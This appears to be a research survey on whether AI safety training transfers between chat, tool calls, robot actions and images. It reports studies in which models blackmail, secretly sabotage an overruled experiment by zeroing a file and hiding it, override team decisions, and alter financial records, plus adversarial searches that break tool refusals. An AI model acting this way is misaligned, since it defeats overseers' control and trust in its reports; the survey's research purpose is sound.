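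### Tools or wording

The versions in Gupta's study differed in wording as well as in whether the model had tools. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the others named particular ones, for example by asking the model to use the patient record tool. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the remaining failures to the tools themselves. "Use the record tool" may sound more like routine work than "get me the patient's record."

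Cartagena and Teixeira provide some evidence that naming a tool in a request matters little. Half of their requests named the tool and half described only the goal, and the choice of wording made a significant difference in only one of the six models, GPT-5.2.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested this possibility more directly by keeping the harmful request the same and changing only the instructions around it. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of requests in ordinary chat and 96% when the instructions described it as an agent but gave it no tools. Refusals fell to 55% when it was shown the tools but told to answer in prose, and to 10% when it was told to make the tool call. All eight models refused less when shown the tools, and their total drop from chat to tool use ranged from 16 to 84 percentage points. Tools therefore reduce refusals even when the request is the same, but part of the total drop comes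 from the instruction to make the call.

The researchers also looked for neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In all seven models where they could do this, switching off the neurons selected for tool use weakened the harm signal during tool use more than switching off those selected for chat. In chat, the reverse was true. So the signal for the same harm seems to depend on partly different neurons in each setting. Attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, did not consistently differ in this way.

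Refusals of tool requests were also easier to break than refusals in chat. The researchers took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and automatically searched for added text that would make it comply. Within 40 steps, the search succeeded on every tool request for Llama-3.1-70B and on none of the chat requests. For Gemma-4-12B, it succeeded on 20% of the tool requests and none of the chat requests.

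*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) also compared chat with tool use under identical prompts and rules. Both models followed the rules perfectly in text, but with tools they broke them in up to 85% of cases. They attempted many more violations than they completed because outside safeguards blocked some attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise found that blocking forbidden calls kept private data out of the models' answers but did not detectably reduce the number of attempts.

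*Before Retrieval Begins* tested whether the direction for refusing in text also influences tool calls. Steering along it changed how often four of the seven models fetched a page, with effects ranging from a 71-point drop in Mistral-Nemo to a 12-point rise in Qwen2.5-7B. The text refusal direction can therefore strongly affect a model's actions, but not always in the way expected. Text-only refusal training also reduced harmful calls in some of these models.

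A model can act against its stated values even when both the statement and the action are in text. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 everyday scenarios to compare the values that models expressed with the dialogue they then wrote. The two often conflicted, even when the models reasoned about their values first. An apparent gap between text and tool use may therefore be partly a more general gap between stating a value and applying it. Adding a second chat version of the test, in which the model plays out the action in words, would help to separate the two gaps.

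The gap also appears in tasks that don't involve harm. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that moved around a grid described in text. The models' activations often contained reliable information about where things were and which moves were good, but the models didn't always act on it. A model's failure to act on what it represents about harm may therefore have little to do with how developers trained its values.

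### Robots and danger

A robot may fail to harm anyone simply because it is clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each dangerous task with safe ones that require much the same movement. For example, the robot is asked to insert an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. If it does the first but not the second, it has probably responded to the danger.

Chen and colleagues trained four robot models on demonstrations of the safe tasks only. As the models improved at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, one model, π0, succeeded at 36% of safe tasks and 33% of dangerous ones in simulation. On a real robot arm, the figures were 46% and 40%. For handing things to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, they were 89% and 82%.

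Many of π0's failures on dangerous tasks were botched attempts rather than refusals, so the small difference between its results on safe and dangerous tasks may not reflect caution. In simulation, it reached the point just before causing the harm in 61% of dangerous tasks, nearly twice as often as it completed them. It approached the power socket slightly more often than the harmless slot (80% and 78%).

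These results don't suggest that knowledge of danger constrained the robots' movements, but they also don't establish that the robot models had this knowledge. Chen and colleagues asked a separate vision-language model to judge the dangers, and it flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property. The robot models may have had less of this knowledge, or lost some of it when they were trained to move. Their demonstrations also never included stopping, so they may have recognized a danger without having learned any movement that expressed a refusal. Probing the robot models' activations on each pair of tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

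When Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the arm approached a dangerous task and then withdrew, π0's rate of completing dangerous tasks on the real robot fell from 40% to 0.4%, while its success at safe tasks hardly changed. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs of tasks that looked or sounded nearly alike, such as those with the baby. This suggests that the models had partly learned which scenes and instructions to stop for, rather than what made them dangerous.

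*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) points out that the instructions in *HazardArena* name the hazard, such as putting a phone on a cooktop, so the robot doesn't have to see it. The paper adds that many tests that show the danger only in the picture grade a written answer instead of an action. A test of whether a concept carries over from images to actions has to show the danger only in the scene and grade what the robot does.

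*RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 robot models on edited photographs of scenes in which an action could injure someone, such as a knife near a person's hand. The researchers counted a response as unsafe unless the robot stayed almost completely still. Ten models moved every time, and the other three moved in 96% to nearly 100% of cases. The criterion is too strict to measure danger, because it also counts pulling the knife away from the hand as unsafe. Robot models learn mainly from demonstrations of movement, so the result may show only that they seldom stay still. Training one of the models to stay still in hazardous scenes reduced its unsafe rate from 99% to 10%, but also lowered its success on one set of ordinary tasks from 74% to 64%.

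Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, intervened inside robot models, in the activations that combine the picture and the instruction just before the model chooses a movement. They wrote sentences about objects such as bowls and gasoline cans, and used the activations these produced to find a direction for each concept. A language model rated how dangerous each concept was. For a new task, the method calculates

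$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i|$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present and $w_i$ is its danger rating from 0 to 1. If gasoline has a strength of 0.8 and a rating of 0.9, it adds 0.72. When the total passes a threshold, the method weakens the most dangerous concepts. This reduced the success of harmful instructions and attacks by more than 70%.

Concepts located using sentences can therefore affect what a robot does. But the danger ratings came from outside the robot model, so the result does not show that the model itself represented gasoline on a stove as dangerous. A robot may also have good reason to handle gasoline, for example to move a can away from a heater, and weakening the concept could interfere with that.

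### Whether an action is a modality

In a matched test, only the kind of output changes, so the model doesn't have to interpret a new kind of input as Molyneux's man did. If the model recognizes the harm in chat but still makes the harmful tool call, the failure is more likely to be in how it uses the concept to choose an action than in the concept itself.

Philosophers have also asked a version of Molyneux's question about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that people have two visual systems, one for recognizing things and one for guiding movement. Gallagher therefore asked whether a newly sighted person could automatically grasp an object by sight alone. Such a person might open their hand to the right width for a cube without being able to say that it was the cube. Ferretti objects that long blindness impairs the visual processing needed for both recognition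 and movement, so these patients would not be ready for a grasping test either. The experiments on newborns and dark-reared chicks were closer to a test of action, since their subjects responded by looking or approaching.

Tool-using models often show the reverse pattern, describing a request as harmful and then carrying it out. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the process for words. This would fit the partly different neurons that Rodríguez and colleagues found. But any separation is only partial, because the harm direction from chat still works fairly well with tools, and steering text refusal can greatly change how often a model makes a call. A model also produces words and calls from the same final layer, whereas a person speaks and grasps with different parts of the body.

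The grasping test shares a weakness with tests of tool calls. Someone who reaches for a cube and misses may have seen its shape clearly but lack practice guiding their hand by sight. Similarly, a model that makes no harmful call may be bad at using tools. In both cases, researchers need a matched harmless task, as in *HazardArena*, to show that the person or model could have performed the action.

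A tool call can still act as a modality in something like Molyneux's sense, because a model can also read one. It processes each part of a call as it writes the next, and researchers can show it a finished call that somebody else wrote. They could ask the model to judge a harmful action described in prose, then to judge the equivalent tool call, and then give it the tool and ask it to carry out the action. Suppose it judges 95% of the descriptions and 90% of the calls correctly, but makes the harmful call in half the cases. Its concept of harm would extend to tool calls, and most of the failure would be in not acting on that concept. If it judged only 55% of the calls correctly, its concept of harm would probably not extend to tool calls, provided that it understood what the tools did.

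## Training in one modality and testing in another

When a finished model refuses to help with a bomb, both in response to text and in response to a photograph, outsiders usually can't tell whether the refusal carried over from text or the developers also trained the model on harmful photographs. Researchers can test for carryover by teaching a model a value in one modality, testing it in another, and comparing the results with those of the same model before training. Comparing representations or steering a model can show that what it learns in one modality could carry over to another, but only a training experiment shows whether it does.

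As in other tests of refusal, researchers have to check that the model still answers harmless requests. They also need to know how well the training worked in the modality it used. If a model still answers half of harmful typed requests after text training, there is no reason to expect it to do better with pictures.

### From chat advice to tool use

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, a model reads company emails and learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that Claude 4 did such things mainly because its safety training was nearly all chat and left gaps in how it behaved with tools.

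They considered two other explanations: that value training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or that the behavior had spread from training in other skills. They rejected both because further training made their experimental models behave better. But that training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is better evidence against the first explanation than the second.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

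| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The similar scenarios had much the same form as the tests, so they don't show whether a value carries over from chat to actions. The advice chats do, because in them the model only wrote text. A user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. In the tests, the model faced the dilemma itself and had tools to act with. Training on the advice chats worked as well as training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained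 on them also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior, so it had not just learned to pass the three tests.

In another experiment, the researchers took chat exercises in which users made harmful requests. They kept the users' words but added descriptions of tools that were no use for the request, along with longer and more varied system prompts. Mixing these exercises into training made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the three scenarios. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell which helped. If it was the tools, part of the original problem may have been that the model had learned to refuse only when no tools were present. That would fit the finding that models refuse less when tools are present, even if told to answer in prose.

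### Principles, data quality or character

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. Their best evidence is the difference between 15% and 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of training examples, but it gave more of its ethical reasons in the second.

The quality of the answers could also explain the difference. The researchers got the better answers by giving the model instructions about honesty, oversight and admitting uncertainty, which they removed before training. Those instructions probably changed more than the reasons in the answers. The chat advice has the same problem, because the last step in preparing it was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document about Claude's values and character. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with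 no extra training. So training on chat advice about ethics doesn't automatically improve a model's behavior when it uses tools. But the rewriting may have improved both the principles in the answers and their general quality. To separate these effects, researchers could train one model on clumsy answers that give good reasons and another on polished answers that give none.

A third explanation is that a model's conduct depends on the character it is playing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct may be tied to the Claude character. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that without enough relevant safety training, a model defaults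 to behaving like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on.

If character is the explanation, a lesson could carry over from chat to tools without changing the model's concept of harm. The model would still have to recognize blackmail as something its character wouldn't do, but it may have been able to do that before the extra training. In a sample of reasoning from before that training, a model called using the affair an "ethical gray area" that "could be considered blackmail", and then decided to use it. After the advice training, a model considered the same threat and rejected it as manipulative. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the training mainly changed how the model acted on a classification it could already make.

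### The failures found in summer 2026

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods, scored 0% on the original tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) then looked for other kinds of failure. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment that it thinks would stop another model from saying it withdraws its consent. The team has overruled the objection, and the experiment is due to start.

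The five Claude models each interfered without permission in 2 to 13 of 20 runs, 39 of 100 in total. They put the experiment on hold, for example, but always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11. In one run it secretly replaced a file with zeros, so that the experiment would appear to succeed while doing nothing.

Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one partly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often they would do this at work. But Claude models that had largely stopped blackmailing people would still override a decision that wasn't theirs to make. Training a model to reason about ethics may not teach it when to leave a decision to someone else, and might even make it more willing to act on its own judgment. We also can't attribute the Claude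 models' openness to Anthropic's training, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 also disclosed every intervention they made.

In a second scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. In one run it replaced a spreadsheet line that recorded a $35,000 transfer to him, but later refused to rewrite the board's minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. The model may recognize a false statement more easily than a misleading edit. But the founder had told it the spreadsheet line was outdated, and the request to invent the board's approval was more blatant.

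### Training on text refusals

Advice about dilemmas may teach a model many things besides refusing. *Before Retrieval Begins* (October 2026) reports a pilot experiment with simpler training data. The researchers trained seven small models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none involving a tool. They then tested the models on 296 other harmful requests, giving them a tool for fetching a web page that would help with the request.

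In three models the results are clear enough to interpret. The last column shows what happened when the researchers steered the original models along their direction for refusing in text:

| Model | Fetched the page before training | Change after training | Change from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | −62 points | −71 points |
| Hermes-3 | 85% | −55 points | −33 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | −20 points | −6 points |

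After training, these models still fetched the page for 95 to 99% of harmless requests, so they hadn't just stopped using the tool. Training them on what to write had changed how they acted. But even Mistral-Nemo, which improved most, fetched the page for about 28% of harmful requests.

The three models rank in the same order in the last two columns. The more the text refusal direction already influenced a model's tool calls, the more its training on text refusals carried over. One would expect this if the training strengthened a state that words and actions share. With only three models, the orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same pretrained network, so the large difference between them must have arisen in later training.

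The results for the other four models are harder to interpret. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fetched the page for only 81% of harmless requests. Two models stopped using the tool on harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, and the tool could only read web pages, so models might respond differently if they could send money or delete files.

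### Bringing pictures closer to words

Training on text might carry over to images better if a model represented the two more similarly. The modality gap is a systematic difference between a model's representations of text and images, whatever their content. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues found that the distance between the representations of a piece of an image and a word was more than 30 times the distance between those of two words. Among the models they compared, those with larger gaps gave more unsafe answers. The correlation was 0.71 when they measured the gap in the finished models and 0.78 when they measured it after caption training, before the models learned to follow instructions about images. They compared only a handful of models, which also differed in other ways.

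The better evidence comes from changing the gap. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty for distance during caption training:

$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{caption}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the caption, $v_a$ is one of $m$ pieces of the picture, $t_b$ is one of $n$ words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each piece and each word is a single number, with the picture at 10 and 12 and the words at 1 and 3. The average squared distance between a piece and a word is 83. If training moves the picture to 1 and 3, the average falls to 2. Moving both pieces to 2 lowers it to 1, but then the model can't tell them apart, which $L_{\text{caption}}$ has to prevent. The penalty doesn't take harm into account, so it pulls a photograph of a bomb toward whatever words are in its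 caption.

Across seven sets of test questions, ReGap reduced LLaVA's unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8% on average. It helped most when the typed request was harmful. When such requests came with real photographs, unsafe answers fell from 68% to 52%, compared with 26% for the original language model given the same requests without a picture. ReGap did much less when the words were harmless and the harm was in the picture, reducing unsafe answers from 31.4% to 29.8% for computer-generated pictures and from 59.0% to 58.8% for one set of written instructions shown as images.

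So in LLaVA, ReGap mostly seems to have stopped pictures from interfering with the refusal of harmful text, which is what correcting an offset would do. It did less to help the model recognize harm that it had to see. ShareGPT4V, another adapted model, is a partial exception, because its unsafe answers to the written instructions fell from 47% to 35%. Yang and colleagues also compare their averages with the language model's 12.4% on text alone. That target is too strict, because removing the picture from some of these tests removes the harm too.

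### Unlearning from text to images and back

Adapted models inherit much of their tendency to refuse from a language model, so they already provide a rough test of whether text-only safety training carries over to images. *Text2VLM* (2025) converted harmful text prompts into prompts that combine text and images. The LLaVA and VILA models it tested refused the converted prompts less often, especially on medical subjects. But some of these models were already poor at refusing the original text, so they had little tendency to refuse that could carry over.

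Balaji and colleagues had better control over what their models learned, because they did the unlearning themselves. After unlearning on text, three older vision-language models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of harmful images. But the images showed written instructions, which the models only had to read, so the result is weak evidence about photographs of harmful scenes.

For the other direction, the researchers used 1,500 harmful combinations of pictures and text, then tested the models on 72 typed requests about the same subjects. A safety classifier counted the harmful answers:

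| Model | Images, before | Images, after | Typed requests, before | Typed requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.1% | 2.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| IDEFICS | 28.5% | 7.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 26.9% | 1.2% | 15.3% | 2.8% |

The gap between modalities is clearest in LLaVA. In IDEFICS, unlearning left almost as many harmful answers to images as to typed requests, so the main problem may have been that unlearning didn't fully work even on text. The test was also small. LLaVA's 13.9% is 10 answers out of 72, and InstructBLIP's 2.8% is two. The classifier probably also missed some harmful answers, since it caught only about half of those that human judges identified in a sample.

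The researchers also trained different parts of each model. Unlearning on images carried over to typed requests only when they trained the language model. It didn't carry over when they trained just the image encoder or just the part that connects the encoder to the language model. In LLaVA it couldn't have, because a typed request without a picture never passes through those parts. Developers who want training on images to affect how a model handles text have to train layers that process both.

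Unlearning on text stopped nearly all of LLaVA's harmful answers to harmful images, but barely changed how it represented those images. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the training changed a later decision that text and images share. This helps developers who want text training to carry over to images, but only for images that already produce the internal state this decision depends on. Images of writing may produce it much more reliably than photographs do.

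The finding that other images of written instructions could get around text unlearning 58 to 69% of the time also overstates the problem, because it counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase, including some gibberish. The classifier judged 16 to 39% of the answers harmful, which is still serious.

### Leaving one modality out

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer among text, images, video and audio. OmniGuard is a model that checks whether material is safe and explains its decision. The researchers trained versions of it on three of the four modalities and tested each version on the fourth.

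They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two things: what share of the items OmniGuard flagged were harmful ($P$), and what share of the harmful items it flagged ($R$). The score is $2PR/(P+R)$, here out of 100. This table adds the scores of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the model OmniGuard started from, averaged over the tests that Zhu and colleagues used for each modality:

| Modality tested | Before safety training | Trained on the other three | Modality included in training |
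|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

OmniGuard gained 22 points on images when its training included images, and 20.5 when it was trained only on the other three modalities. On text, it scored 88.1 with text examples in its training and 84.7 without them. Both text scores are well above the 77.2 that Zhu and colleagues report elsewhere for the fully trained OmniGuard, so comparing them with the original model's text score wouldn't be safe.

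Zhu and colleagues summarize the results as an average F1 of 79.4 for unseen modalities and 81.8 for seen ones, excluding audio. With audio included, the averages are 75.8 and 77.5, so the gap is about two points either way.

However, the modality left out was always fairly similar to one of the others. Video is made of images, and one of the two audio tests consisted of written prompts read aloud by a synthetic voice. OmniGuard even scored slightly lower on audio when its training included audio. Zhu and colleagues explain that this lower score is an average that includes a version trained without text, which did worse on the synthetic speech. OmniGuard was apparently learning about spoken prompts from written ones. Training on text alone and testing on photographs would be a harder test.

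OmniGuard is also a classifier, so its scores measure how well it recognizes harm. It flags harmful material for another system to act on, and never has to refuse a user or withhold a tool call. The small gap is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to recognize harm in a modality without safety examples from it, but it doesn't show whether the same model would refuse to help.

### When harmful training spreads

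Harmful behavior learned in training can also carry over. Earlier work had found that training a language model only to write insecure code could make it hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small vision-language model. They trained it on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with questions and racist answers. They then tested it on questions about everyday photographs and, separately, on text questions about general subjects. A second model rated how misaligned the answers were, from 0 to 100.

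The damage depended on how many parameters the training could change. With the fewest, the average score for photographs was 39.1, compared with 1.4 for the original model, while the score for text was only 1.2. With 16 times as many, the scores were 70.7 for photographs and 41.2 for text. So the smaller change damaged the model's responses to photographs but left its responses to text nearly intact, and the larger one damaged both. These averages use the worst of three answers to each question, which raises them, but Gulati and Raval found the same trend when they averaged all three.

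Developers who tested only in text could have missed the damage from the small change. But modality may not explain the whole gap, because the photograph questions had the same form as the training examples and the text questions were about other things. It would be fairer to ask the model the same question about a photograph and about a written description of it. Gulati and Raval trained only with pictures, so a separate experiment is needed to test whether harmful training in text worsens a model's behavior with pictures.

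Like unlearning in LLaVA, the harmful lessons carried over only partly from images to text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) suggests a reason. It compares language models with versions also trained on images, using a task that is much easier with a picture. Visual training didn't make the models meaningfully better at the text version. The paper concludes that the usual training teaches a model to use visual features when an image is present, but not to think visually about text. If values are like this skill, those learned from images may stay inactive until the model receives an image. Values learned from text should carry over better, because nearly every request with an image also contains text.

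### How much new data closes the gap

Held's patients got better at matching shapes they had felt to shapes they saw, without any lessons. They looked at and handled things between the tests, so no one can say how many examples they needed. Researchers training a model can count the examples they add.

*Compositional Unalignment* used just 700 everyday photographs, each paired with two prompts, one harmless and one that became harmful only in combination with the photograph. It trained two models to answer the first kind and refuse the second. A separate test covered the same kind of harm. In one example, the prompt asks for the warmest place to put one's hands and the picture shows a fire. Safe responses on this test rose from 26.3% to 69.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 13.2% to 73.7% in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

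The models refused only somewhat more harmless requests, with Qwen's rate of wrong refusals rising from 0.2% to 7.0%. When Qwen was trained with a more elaborate method that used about 123,000 examples, its rate of safe responses was 61.1% and its rate of wrong refusals was 42.3%. So the content of the examples can matter more than their number.

Developers may sometimes need examples from the new modality only to decide which parts of a model to train. Balaji and colleagues used about 50 typed requests to find which parts of LLaVA linked pictures and text most strongly. They didn't train on those requests, and they limited the unlearning on pictures to those parts. Harmful answers to the 72 typed requests fell from ten to one, but LLaVA didn't refuse more often, and many of its answers were incoherent. The researchers also picked the best version of the method using the same tests, so the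 result looks somewhat better than it would on new requests.

Other gaps take more data to close. Gulati and Raval tried to repair their misaligned model with about 2,000 harmless examples on other subjects. Its misalignment score on photographs fell from 70.7 to 40.8, still far above the original model's 1.4. Undoing harmful behavior may be harder than extending good behavior, or the harmless examples may have been too different from the ones that caused the misalignment.

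Fast learning suggests that a model is connecting things it already knows. Qwen presumably knew that fire burns and could see the fire in the picture, so 700 refusals may have taught it only to connect the two. But it could also have learned something narrower, such as distrust of cheerful questions about photographs. The same doubt applies to Held's patients, who may have improved by finding a good strategy for the test.

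Researchers could check how much earlier text training contributes by measuring how many new examples it saves:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{text first}}}{n_{\text{no text}}}$$

Suppose a model that has learned to refuse harmful text needs 100 picture examples before it refuses 90% of harmful pictures, and an otherwise identical model without the text training needs 1,000. The text training has reduced the number of picture examples needed by 90%. If both models need 100, the text training contributed nothing, even though the text-trained model learned quickly.
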